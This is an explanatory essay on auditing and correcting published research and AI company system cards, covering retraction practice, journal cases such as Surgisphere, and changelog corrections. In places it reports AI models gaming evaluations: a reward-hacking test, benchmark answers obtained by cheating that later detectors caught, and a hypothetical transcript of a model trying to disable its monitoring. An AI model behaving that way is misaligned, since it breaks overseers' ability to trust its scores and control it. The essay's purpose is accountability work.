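The simplest way to audit a report under confidentiality is **certified reproduction**, in which a trusted third party reruns the analysis and certifies that it gives the published result. Christophe Pérignon and colleagues described a French scheme for doing this with confidential data in *Science* in 2019. A reviewer from the certification agency, cascad, gets access to the data in a secure environment, runs the researchers' code and compares the output with the tables in the paper. Readers see the certificate but not the data. An AI company could have its benchmark scores certified in the same way before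 it publishes a system card, which would catch copying errors and miscounts but not a faulty test like Sakana's.

A company can also commit to its evidence in advance by publishing a **hash**, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, while changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash or, in practice, create a second file with the same hash. If a company publishes the hash of its test plan before the test and later swaps in a more favourable measure, as Study 329 did, anyone who sees the plan can detect the change. Anthropic could likewise publish the hash of each unredacted risk report. A court or regulator that obtained a copy years later could then confirm that it was the original text.

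The hash does not show that the contents are true or complete, and a company could hash several plans and reveal only the convenient one. Outsiders can also guess a short secret from its hash. If Anthropic had published the hash of the figure "1.97" by itself, an outsider could have found the match in at most a thousand attempts by hashing every number from 0.01 to 10.00. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this.

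Some disputes are about which model produced a result. For example, nobody outside OpenAI could establish which version of o3 had earned the FrontierMath score that the company announced. **Provable inference** addresses this with cryptography. The company publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Like a hash, the commitment ties the company to those weights without revealing them. When the model answers a question, the company also computes a proof that the answer came from those weights and that question. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything about the weights.

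Producing the proofs takes a great deal of computing. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and a long answer takes thousands of passes, often through much larger models. A proof also doesn't show how many attempts the company made before choosing the one it published. With less computing, an auditor can rerun a few of the answers on the committed weights at the company's premises. This again requires some trust in the auditor, but very little reliance on its judgement.

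A few reruns can be enough to audit a report if the records are chosen at random. Suppose 2% of the records behind a report are wrong. The chance that 150 randomly chosen records are all correct is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, so an auditor who checks 150 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. This chance hardly depends on the total number of records, so 150 is enough for ten thousand transcripts or a million. To detect an error rate of 1% with the same confidence, the auditor needs to check about 300.

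The auditor has to choose the sample of records from a complete list. If the company chose, it could leave out bad records, and if it knew the sample in advance, it could alter them. Hashing helps here too, because the company can publish a hash of the full list before the auditor draws the sample. The work can still be slow, as it was for the Study 329 team, though a transcript of an AI test is usually much quicker to read than a patient's forms.

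Sampling can find common errors but usually misses rare ones. If one transcript in 10,000 shows a model trying to disable its monitoring, and the company left it out of its count, a random sample of 150 has a 1.5% chance of including it. An auditor who wants to be sure of finding such a transcript has to search all 10,000.

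## Deciding between a correction, an expression of concern and a retraction

A reanalysis or an audit can show that a published report is wrong, but the report stays unchanged until someone attaches a notice. For a journal article, the editor chooses the notice. Nine of the ten publishers that Oppenlaender compared belong to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), so their editors are supposed to follow its guidance. In 2025 COPE revised its retraction guidelines and added separate guidance on expressions of concern.

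According to COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), the purpose of retraction is to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors". An editor therefore doesn't need to know who did what. Natalie Ridgway, COPE's executive officer, explained in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) that editors judge whether the paper is credible, while the authors' institutions judge intent and blame. The publisher can advise, but the editor makes the final decision unless the editor is compromised or has a conflict of interest.

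### From complaint to notice

An editor who receives a complaint can apply the guidance as four questions:

1. Is the complaint specific and credible? A mere disagreement about interpretation belongs in a letter or a rival paper.
2. Is there enough evidence to settle it soon? If not, and the answer is likely to take several months, the editor should publish an expression of concern.
3. If the complaint is right, do the conclusions survive? If they do, and nobody has committed misconduct, a correction is enough.
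4. Is there clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, or of serious misconduct? If so, the editor should retract.

The fourth question covers many grounds for retraction. Science Editor lists fabrication, plagiarism, duplicate publication, unethical research, compromised peer review and failure to disclose a major conflict of interest. An editor can also retract if nobody can verify who wrote the article, or if a review's conclusions rest on papers that other editors have since corrected or retracted. Several of these grounds, including the doubts about authorship that led to the glyphosate review's retraction, don't show whether the findings are true.

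A notice should tell readers what went wrong. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2019) called for the reasons and the name of whoever was retracting the article, in factual language. The 2025 version adds that the notice should mention any outside investigation that bears on the case and may name the person who raised the problem, with that person's permission. *Scientific Misconduct*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), calls for the notice and the article to link to each other, and for the word "retracted" to appear on the abstract, the full text and the PDF. Many notices don't meet these standards. Nancy Chescheir, COPE's chair, told Retraction Watch that "sometimes a retraction notice will just say this paper has been retracted."

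### Deadlines

Editors should publish a retraction as soon as they are confident that the article is unreliable. COPE says they should not delay it because authors or institutions are slow or uncooperative, because the journal has not yet published a critical letter, or because an institution has not finished its investigation.

The guidance does not set a deadline. Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland, whose complaints have led to many retractions, called the advice on timing "too vague". He thinks a notice should appear within a few weeks of the decision to retract. It can now take many months. Chescheir replied that the time needed to reach a decision varies too widely for a fixed limit, and that an expression of concern can warn readers in the meantime.

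Her reply is reasonable for investigations, since a duplicated image might take a week to check and a clinical trial might take a year. But Grey was asking about the period after the editor has decided, when someone only has to write the notice and perhaps have a lawyer read it. COPE could set a time limit for that step without rushing any investigation.

Expressions of concern are often late too. *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest* examined 97 articles that journals had flagged over conflicts of interest and found a median of 2,444 days, or almost seven years, between publication and the expression of concern. Much of that time may have passed before anyone complained. The name of the notice may also discourage editors from using it. A commenter on COPE's *Expressions of concern*, a discussion page from 2018, argued that "concern" implies something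 is wrong, so editors wait until they are sure, by which time they hardly need a provisional notice.

After publishing an expression of concern, the editor may conclude that the article needs no change, replace the notice with a correction or retraction, or find that nobody can resolve the matter. In the last case, the notice can stay on the article permanently. Retraction Watch had complained in *When — and how — should journals flag papers that don’t quite meet retraction* (2018) that these notices could remain indefinitely and leave researchers unsure what to make of the paper. The new guidance at least requires editors to state which outcome they have reached, though a permanent warning does little to help someone decide whether to use the result.

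COPE can do little about an editor who ignores all this. It brought back a formal code of conduct for members in summer 2026, and The Scholarly Kitchen quotes Ridgway promising a more robust complaints process. But she also stressed that COPE "is not a regulator".

### Authors who cannot or will not show the data

The guidance is least helpful when the editor asks for the data and doesn't get them. COPE advises that if an editor is uncertain because of an "inability to obtain information", a retraction might not be appropriate, but an expression of concern might be. Taken literally, this means the critic has to supply credible doubts to get an expression of concern and clear evidence to get a retraction, while the authors have to produce the data only if they want the expression of concern lifted.

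Authors with bad data have a reason not to share it, because the editor may find clear evidence of the problem and retract the paper. If they refuse, the worst they face is an expression of concern.

Other parts of the guidance give the editor more freedom to retract. Lack of cooperation should not delay a retraction, and "serious concerns about accountability for the research" are a ground for one. Since a retraction doesn't have to declare a finding false, it is a fair response when nobody can verify a result and someone has given good reason to doubt it.

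How much a refusal should count depends on how easily an honest team could have complied. In an invented example, suppose editors receive credible complaints about 100 recent articles, of which 50 are sound, and offer each team a confidential inspection by a neutral expert. If 90% of the teams with sound articles accept and 20% of the others do, 5 sound articles and 40 unsound ones end in refusal, so an article whose authors refuse has only an 11% chance of being sound. Now suppose the articles are 20 years old, and only 30% of the teams with sound articles and 10% of the others can still find their data. The data are then missing for 35 sound articles and 45 unsound ones, so an article with missing data has a 44% chance of being sound. Retraction looks right for the recent articles whose authors refuse, but harsh for the old ones with missing data.

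An editor once brought COPE a case much like the second one, in which the data behind a questioned paper were no longer available. The options discussed included a corrigendum, a note recording the editors' concern that the analyses might be faulty, and a retraction, which would have required a university investigation. Without new evidence, the note was the most defensible option, because nobody could calculate the correct figures for a corrigendum. Age is also the strongest point in Borgert and colleagues' complaint that the glyphosate editor relied on a retired author's single failure to reply about a 25-year-old review.

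In practice, editors put the burden of proof on authors, at least when a document that should exist is missing. *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance in publications* counts 64 retractions and 270 expressions of concern over research from IHU-Méditerranée Infection, a hospital institute in Marseille. In one case, an article described a study as prospective, but a university representative told editors at the publisher PLoS that it had been retrospective and needed no written consent. The editors said that this response "did not resolve the concerns" and retracted the article, without having to prove that the study lacked approval.

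A company may be right to keep its data from the public, and a competitor could use a complaint to try to learn its secrets. These are reasons to make an inspection confidential, but much weaker reasons to refuse one. If an editor offers a confidential inspection and the company refuses, the editor has a good case for retracting a recent paper.

### Surgisphere: 13 days

On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of 96,032 Covid-19 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. It reported that 18.0% of those who took the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine died in hospital, against 9.3% of a comparison group. The drug still seemed to raise the risk of death by about a third after adjustment for differences between the groups. Three days later the World Health Organization announced that it had paused its own trial of the drug. The data came from Surgisphere, a small company near Chicago whose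 founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the four authors.

The patient counts revealed the problem. On 28 May *The Guardian* reported that the study claimed 73 deaths in five Australian hospitals by 21 April, when all of Australia had recorded 67. The same day, James Watson, a statistician who worked on a rival trial of the drug, published an open letter with more than 100 other researchers. They pointed out that the African figures would mean Surgisphere's hospitals had treated about a quarter of the continent's recorded cases and seen 40% of its deaths, while keeping detailed electronic records on each patient. They asked for the data or an independent audit.

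*The Lancet* first issued a correction, the smallest of the three notices. Surgisphere had explained that it filed an Asian hospital under Australia, so the journal moved the hospital and left the conclusion unchanged. Choosing a correction was an understandable mistake. The impossible count for Australia mattered mainly because it gave reason to doubt that the database was real, and the correction didn't address that doubt.

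By 3 June expressions of concern had been added by both *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published another Surgisphere study on 1 May. Desai's co-authors had commissioned an outside audit, but Surgisphere cited confidentiality and refused to give the auditors the full data set, its contracts with hospitals or its own audit report. Both journals retracted the studies on 4 June.

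The journals retracted the Surgisphere papers without proof that the company had invented its patients. The notices said that the authors could not vouch for the data, and the journals treated that as sufficient. It helped that the authors themselves asked for the retractions, since an editor would probably have taken longer if all four had defended the paper. Surgisphere's refusal to give auditors the records was also hard to excuse, because it had supposedly collected them within the previous six months and the auditors had offered to keep them private.

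A large British trial, RECOVERY, soon found that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients. Of those who received it, 27% died within 28 days, against 25% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Surgisphere's paper had therefore correctly reported that the drug did not save lives, but *The Lancet* was still right to retract it because its numbers added nothing to what anyone knew.

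### VIGOR: three missing heart attacks

Merck's VIGOR trial compared the company's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, with an older drug, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Claire Bombardier and her co-authors reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 that Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems. Their heart attack figures were based on 17 in the Vioxx group and 4 in the naproxen group. The article left out three more patients on Vioxx who had heart attacks before the trial ended.

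Adding the three missing heart attacks only raises the ratio between the groups from about 4 to about 5. But it weakens the article's reassurance that the excess was significant only among the 4% of patients whose medical history meant they should have been taking aspirin. All three were in the other 96%, where they changed the count from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4. If the drugs were equally safe, chance would produce a gap as large as the first about one time in four, and as large as the second about one time in thirteen. The second result is still not significant by the usual standard, but a doctor whose patients had no such history would have had more reason to worry.

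Merck had told the US Food and Drug Administration about the three heart attacks in October 2000, before the article appeared, and the agency put them on its website in February 2001. In December 2005, five years after publication and more than a year after Merck had taken Vioxx off the market, the journal's editors published an expression of concern and asked the authors for a correction. By then, lawyers suing Merck had obtained a company memo from July 2000 showing that at least two of the authors had known about the heart attacks months before publication.

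The authors refused. They replied in 2006 that all three heart attacks came after 10 February 2000, the trial's cut-off date for counting heart problems, and that including them would have meant changing the rules after the fact. The editors answered that the trial had kept counting stomach problems, where Vioxx looked good, until 10 March. Nobody had told the editors about the two dates, and they reaffirmed the expression of concern.

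The authors' defence is a fair answer to the charge that they deleted inconvenient data, but it does not explain why the article left out the different dates and the later cases, which would have taken two sentences to mention. The editors' choice of an expression of concern, which became permanent, is also hard to reconcile with today's guidance. By December 2005 the number and timing of the heart attacks were known, so there was little left to resolve. The finding about stomach problems still stood, so the case called for a correction, written by the editors if necessary.

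### The Majorana papers

Microsoft has spent many years trying to build a quantum computer from Majorana zero modes. Theorists expect to find these states at the ends of certain very thin wires, and the states should be unusually resistant to errors. One sign of them would be a plateau in the wire's electrical conductance at zero voltage, which should rise to 2*e*²/*h* and stay there as researchers vary the conditions (*e* is the charge of an electron and *h* is Planck's constant). In March 2018 a team led by Leo Kouwenhoven, who worked for Microsoft at Delft University of Technology, reported such a plateau in *Nature*.

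Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, physicists who had worked in Kouwenhoven's group, asked the team for more data than the paper showed, and the team supplied it. In ranges that the published figures left out, the conductance kept rising past the plateau. *Nature* published an expression of concern in April 2020, and the authors retracted the paper in March 2021, almost three years after it appeared. In their notice, they admitted that they had adjusted some of the data without saying so and had mislabelled an axis, and that they could no longer claim to have seen the plateau.

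Four outside physicists who investigated for Delft found no sign that the team had meant to deceive anyone. They thought the team had got carried away and picked out the data that fitted what it hoped to see. Frolov and Mourik were less forgiving. This disagreement didn't matter to the editor's decision, because the full data were clear evidence that the finding was unreliable.

The Delft team's paper was retracted because the team shared its data. If it had refused, *Nature* might well have left an expression of concern in place for years. The team deserves credit for sharing the data, but a rule is weak if it works only when authors cooperate.

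Journals have handled related papers differently. In 2022, *Nature* retracted another paper, a 2017 report from an overlapping team on how to grow the wires. *Science* attached an expression of concern in 2021 to a paper by a Copenhagen group that also worked with Microsoft, and replaced it with a correction four years later. *Nature* published a new Microsoft paper in February 2025, and its editors added a statement to the peer-review file that the results were not evidence of Majorana zero modes in the devices. Microsoft announced a chip based on those devices the same day. The editors' caution was sensible, but few people who read about the chip will have opened the peer-review file.

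### How publishers differ

All three cases involved prominent journals and a great deal of outside attention. For ordinary papers, a good deal depends on who published them. Oppenlaender compared ten publishers' entries in the Retraction Watch database up to February 2026:

| Publisher | Retractions | Expressions of concern | Median days from publication to retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 10,094 | 1 | 41 |
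| ACM | 354 | 1 | 189 |
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 22 | 480 |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 575 | 558 |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 726 | 643 |
| IOS Press | 1,671 | 1 | 651 |
| Taylor & Francis | 2,314 | 201 | 758 |
| SAGE | 1,217 | 467 | 818 |
| Wiley | 3,817 | 87 | 940 |
| PLoS | 1,080 | 212 | 1,568 |

SAGE has issued roughly one expression of concern for every three retractions, Wiley one for every 44, and the two computing societies almost none. The database's coverage of notices other than retractions is incomplete, but that probably doesn't explain such large differences. Some publishers seem to warn readers while they investigate, and others say nothing until they have decided.

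The last column can mislead because it counts time from publication, so a publisher that goes back to investigate old papers will look slow. PLoS retracts papers most often for problems with data and images, which can take years to find. IEEE's median of 41 days mostly reflects conference papers that it removed in bulk.

ACM, the computing society, describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high", whereas COPE asks for clear evidence. Seven of the ten most common reasons for retraction elsewhere, including plagiarism and misconduct, never occur in ACM's record. Its first retraction dates from 2020, although its digital library opened in 1997. Oppenlaender considers that ACM's authors may be more honest, or that ACM may look less hard for problems, but thinks the threshold explains the pattern best. It is hard to believe that ACM's authors are more honest, because IEEE publishes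 the same kind of work and has retracted thousands of papers. The counts alone can't distinguish between weaker scrutiny and a high threshold. ACM has since extended its policy to six kinds of action, including a corrected version of the published paper.

With a lower threshold, editors might retract sound work. The ten publishers reinstated 98 papers, 86 of them at Elsevier, against 46,087 retractions. The small number of reinstatements is reassuring, but authors who think they were wronged may not know how to appeal or may not bother.

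### Machine-learning conferences

Critics of Google's chip-placement paper could complain to an editor because it appeared in *Nature*. Most machine-learning research goes to three annual conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where critics usually have no editor to contact. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that these conferences have no editorial board with the power to remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and no way for authors or trusted outsiders to attach a correction. The conferences cannot make authors withdraw a paper, and authors rarely do so voluntarily. ICLR allows public comments on submissions, but few people read them.

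Criticism of published papers often appears only in preprints, online comments and tweets. ICML gave a 2022 award to a paper on training models without exposing private data. Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues replied in a preprint that the method protected privacy no better than a naive alternative. Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, and one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced. Readers have to piece that together from comments scattered around the internet. Another researcher found that a new training method had beaten a standard one only because its authors had tuned the standard one badly. He posted this on Twitter but never wrote it up, because he thought the field would not value such a paper.

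Even simple faults leave the conferences unsure what to do, whereas a journal editor would have a policy to consult. An independent analysis found at least 53 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025 that cited one or more nonexistent works. Jessica's *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a sarcastically titled post on a statistics blog, describes the argument that followed over whether to retract such papers or let the authors fix them.

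Schaeffer and colleagues propose that the conferences set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Researchers would submit papers that challenge earlier ones, and reviewers would judge whether the criticism was rigorous, constructive and about something important. The criticised paper's authors would take part in the review. The conference would link an accepted refutation to the original, as a journal links an erratum. The track would cover failed replications and also results that can be reproduced but don't support the conclusions drawn from them.

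A critique written as a sample submission examined a paper that ICLR had selected for a talk in 2025. The paper reported that people preferred text produced with min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next word. The critics found that the paper had left out some of its human ratings and misapplied its statistical tests, and that min-p did no better than existing methods when all the ratings were included. They could check this because the data and code were available.

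One objection to a track for refutations is that the main conferences already accept important ones. Some are accepted, but reviewers tend to be indifferent to criticism of work they don't care about, and a few have ties to its authors. Another objection is that the track would reward nit-picking and feuds. The review criteria are meant to prevent this, but how well they would work depends on reviewers who are already overstretched. NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025. Refutations can also be wrong. The proposal cites a critique of a defence against adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool a model. The critique's authors later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. That seems a reason to give refutations a proper review, which they don't get on social media.

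A more serious limit for industry research is that critics can't refute a claim that is undefined or that they can't test. Carlini complained in 2020 that InstaHide, a prize-winning scheme for hiding training data, was described as private without a definition of the word, so no attack could count as breaking it. Critics face a similar problem when a company reports a score for a model nobody else can run. The track would give critics a place to publish, but it would not give them access to the model or give anyone the authority to retract a paper, as *The Lancet* had when a paper's authors failed to produce the data.

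NeurIPS published Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal in its 2025 proceedings and has since adopted part of it. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began at ICLR in 2018, would become an official track of the 2026 conference. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment and limits presentations to the Sydney site. The call invites work on whether published claims can be reproduced and whether they generalise, which is narrower than the proposal but would cover many of its examples. However, a failed reproduction accepted there is a new paper, and readers of the original may never see it.

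## Correcting a report that the company publishes itself

A company that publishes its own system card also decides whether and how to correct it. This can make correction fast, because the company already has the records and can replace a wrong number the same day, while a journal editor has to ask the authors for data and may then argue with them for months. But nobody can overrule the company if it decides that the number is fine. *The Lancet* could put an expression of concern on the Surgisphere study without its authors' agreement. No outsider can do that to a system card, and a company has little reason to do it to its own. Published corrections therefore cover only the errors that a company found or heard about, accepted and chose to record, and outsiders can't tell how many others there are.

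### The forms a correction takes

The most useful form of correction is a **changelog**, a dated list of changes inside the document. Anthropic puts one near the front of its system cards. The changelog accompanies a **replaced file**, a new version that the company uploads in place of the old one. Without the changelog, readers of the new file would have no sign that the text had changed.

Correcting results in an **addendum**, a separate document that supplements an earlier report, can leave the earlier report wrong. In May 2025 Anthropic published a card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with incorrect results for Impossible Tasks, a test of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good mark by cheating instead of doing the work. The correct results appeared on 5 August in an addendum about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1, but Anthropic did not fix the original card until 2 September.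 During those four weeks, someone who opened only the original card would have read the wrong results.

A company can also correct an old report in its next periodic report, or withdraw the old one. The least helpful form of correction is a **silent edit**, in which the company changes or deletes text without a notice. One example is the deleted post in which Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, credited GPT-5 with solving ten open problems. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had only found existing answers on the internet. Her own column has "(Correct)" in its headline, Bloomberg's usual label for a corrected article, whereas someone who returned to Weil's post would have found nothing.

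Outsiders' quotations are sometimes the easiest way to detect a silent edit. When OpenAI announced its ten mathematical results in August 2026, Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, quoted its claim that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Within a week, Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reported that some mathematicians objected to how OpenAI had done the work. A company might later want to soften such a sweeping claim about novelty, so it helps that someone else recorded the original wording.

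### One correction worked through

Anthropic first reported in its system card that Claude Opus 4.6, working as a single agent, scored 83.97% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. On 6 March 2026, about a month after the card came out, Anthropic lowered the score to 83.73% because better cheating detection had found three more questions that the model had solved in an unintended way. It marked those three answers wrong and did not rerun the questions.

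A reader can check this with a calculator. Three questions out of 1,266 are 0.24% of the total, which is the size of the drop. The score went from 1,063 correct answers to 1,060, and both fractions round to the published percentages. A single run of 1,266 questions can produce only about one in eight of the percentages with two decimal places, so it is mildly reassuring that the original figure is one of them.

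Anthropic also tested a version in which several agents work together. The new detector flagged 11 of that version's solutions. This time the company blocked the web pages that leaked answers and reran the 11 questions, and the agents still got eight right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, again a difference of three questions.

The company thus applied two different rules. If the single agent had been allowed another try and had done as well as the group, it would have recovered about two of its three lost answers, so the corrected 83.73% is probably slightly too low. Anthropic also rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent set-up. The card compares it with set-ups that used less computing power, whose scores may still include answers the model got improperly. If they do, the comparison slightly understates how much the extra computing helped.

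The correction makes little difference to how good the model looks. With 1,266 questions, chance alone moves a score near 84% by about one point in either direction, four times as much as the correction did. The cause of the correction matters more than its size, because a detector that misses cheating on one test may miss it on others. Anthropic had made a similar change on 17 February, when an improved detector found three more cases on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

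Anthropic lowered every score it changed in this card. That is some evidence of good faith, but the largest change was a quarter of a point, and admitting it did the company almost no harm. A correction that moved a model behind a competitor's would be stronger evidence.

### Typing errors, scores and claims

Most changelog entries are one of three things: a typing error, a changed score or a changed claim. The table sorts some of Anthropic's.

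| Card | Date of entry | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 2 September 2025 | Replaced wrong results for Impossible Tasks | Score |
| Opus 4.6 | 6 February 2026 | "Model card" became "system card" | Typing error |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 February 2026 | A promise about "all future models" became one about "all future frontier models" | Claim |
| Opus 4.6 | 6 March 2026 | BrowseComp, 83.97% to 83.73% | Score |
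| Opus 4.8 | 3 June 2026 | "A 1M token limit" became "an unlimited token budget" | Claim |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 11 June 2026 | "Mythos" became "Fable" on several figures | Typing error |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 11 June 2026 | New description of some safeguards | Claim |

A changed claim is easy to overlook because it often looks like a corrected typo. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic promised to report on the risk of sabotage for certain models. Adding "frontier" to the description of those models narrowed the promise, because the company could now skip a model it did not consider among its most advanced. Anthropic explained that the new wording matched its original promise in an earlier card. The entry quotes both versions, so a reader can check them against that card.

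The Opus 4.8 entry corrects a test condition but not the scores. Anthropic had said that a test of teams of agents had a limit of a million tokens (chunks of text, each roughly a short word) when there was none. A token limit restricts how long a model can work, so a rival that had tried to match the scores within a million tokens would have made an unfair comparison.

The change to the safeguards is different because the product itself had changed. Claude Fable 5 went on sale with classifiers, programs that screen requests, to stop people from using it to develop competing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic changed the classifiers so that blocked requests went to an older Opus model. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the description of the classifiers throughout the card and removed a footnote about the alignment of models that had the first version. It kept some discussion of how the first version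 affected the model's welfare, labeled as being about that version. The changelog doesn't include a description of what the first version did.

System cards are prone to this problem because they both record tests and describe a product. The company should update the description when the product changes but keep the original record, since someone investigating an incident from the first two days would need to know which safeguards were running then. It could easily do both by adding the new description beneath the old one.

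Deleting material from a report can also change the evidence. Anthropic removed a quotation from its card for Claude Mythos Preview because a different model had produced it. Deleting it was right, but anyone who had relied on the quotation to judge how Mythos Preview behaves needed to know why it was gone.

### Corrections outside the document

Companies often correct a presentation or an advertisement somewhere other than where the error appeared. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI showed a chart of how often its models deceived users in coding tasks. The chart listed a rate of 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for the older model o3, yet GPT-5 had the shorter bar. OpenAI's written announcement gave GPT-5's rate as 16.5%. On another chart, a score of 52.8% had a taller bar than one of 69.1%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the errors a "mega chart screwup" on social media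 and said the charts in the written announcement were right. His correction was quick and frank, but viewers of the recording still see the wrong charts. The 50.0% figure also made GPT-5 look more deceptive than it was, so OpenAI had good reason to admit the mistake.

In April 2025, Meta advertised its model Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1,417 on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which Meta had mentioned only briefly and did not release. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, then added the released model to its rankings, where it came 32nd. LMArena could correct the score itself because it owned the test and anyone could download the released model. When a company runs a private test on its own model, no outside body can publish a corrected score.

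Some companies, including Google and xAI, have put a "last updated" date on model cards. Readers can see from the date that a file has changed, but they would have to compare two copies to learn what changed.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 is the largest test so far of self-correction by an AI company. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. One of the three concerned Weil classes on eight-dimensional abelian varieties, a topic in algebraic geometry. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI announced the withdrawals in a public history file stored with the manuscripts on GitHub.

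Each withdrawn paper came with an explanation of its flaw, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and updating a citation. A spokesperson said the company tries to fix errors promptly and withdraws papers it can't repair. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that the repository then listed 719 manuscripts.

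The secrecy of the model did not hinder the correction, because the arguments and the links between the papers were visible in the text. Once OpenAI knew that one construction had failed, it could identify the other manuscripts that used it, and it controlled all three. If the papers had been in three different journals, their editors would each have had to reach the same decision.

Because the company hasn't disclosed its methods, mathematicians still can't examine how the model came to drop a sign, or search its other attempts for the same error. They have to check the remaining manuscripts one at a time, whereas a laboratory that finds a faulty thermometer can recheck every experiment that used it.

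Many errors may still be undiscovered. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the AI checker OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions held after revision in all eleven. These preprints may not be typical, but if even half of the remaining 719 manuscripts had a comparable flaw, about 360 would need changes, compared with the 14 that OpenAI revised in the first days. Judging by the eleven, most would need a correction rather than a withdrawal.

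Running more AI checks doesn't always help. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also describes a mathematician's AI-assisted proof of a 2022 conjecture. After one round of repairs, three further reviews by OpenAI's tools found no errors, but OSVerify then caught one that broke the proof. Similar models may well miss the same errors.

Formal proofs are much safer, because Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, rejects a proof with a wrong sign in an essential step. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 of the release's 372 groups of results, choosing famous problems, and labelled 19 as having a Lean version of the headline result. For those 19, a mistake in the written argument affects the exposition but not the theorem, provided the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. Xie was looking for new ideas and did not try to verify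 the proofs. The repository's own catalogue of formalisations marked their review status as "unchecked".

People have examined OpenAI's ten earlier results, from August, more closely. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviewed 18 assessments of them and found no confirmed error that remains in any main result. All ten main results have Lean proofs. The weakest written proof was in the eighth chapter, where one reviewer thought the analysis was too compressed to check and recommended major revision, while the second wanted only minor changes.

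The reviewers also had to correct their own audit. In an early assessment, a reviewer wrote that the sixth chapter confused success with failure in a probability formula. The manuscript used a bar over one symbol to indicate failure, but the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the error was in the extracted text and not in OpenAI's formula. The reviewers withdrew the criticism and left an explanation in the record. They could settle the matter by looking at the original page, but a critic of a system card usually can't check the original evidence when the dispute is about what happened during a test.

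Some people opposed the release for reasons other than accuracy. An association of professional mathematicians called on colleagues to stop working with OpenAI and described the posting of more than 700 documents at once as a display of power, 金融界 reported. The volume is also a practical concern, because OpenAI can produce manuscripts far faster than people can referee them. Its policy of correcting errors promptly depends on many hours of checking, and outsiders may end up doing much of that work unpaid.

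### A revised risk level

Anthropic corrected a conclusion, rather than a number, in its risk report of August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, until April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. Anthropic had used these classifiers since May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging on those platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

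Anthropic published its February risk report while the gap was open, and the report did not consider these platforms. It rated the risk from Anthropic's models as very low. In August the company revised its assessment, saying that the risk in February had been low rather than very low.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

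That is probably right, but the check was least thorough for the conversations that mattered most. Anthropic acknowledged that before April someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its contractors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's conversations would have been among the 378. Even if 35 of those had been worrying, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 5% chance of missing all of them. A small team could have read the other 348 in a few days.

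No outsider could have found this error, because the February report was internally consistent and gave no sign that platforms were missing. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it, and The Next Web writes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The timing is harder to defend, because if Anthropic understood the gap when it closed it in April, it left a rating it had reason to doubt in place for about four months. A two-sentence notice on the February report would have been enough until the full analysis was ready.

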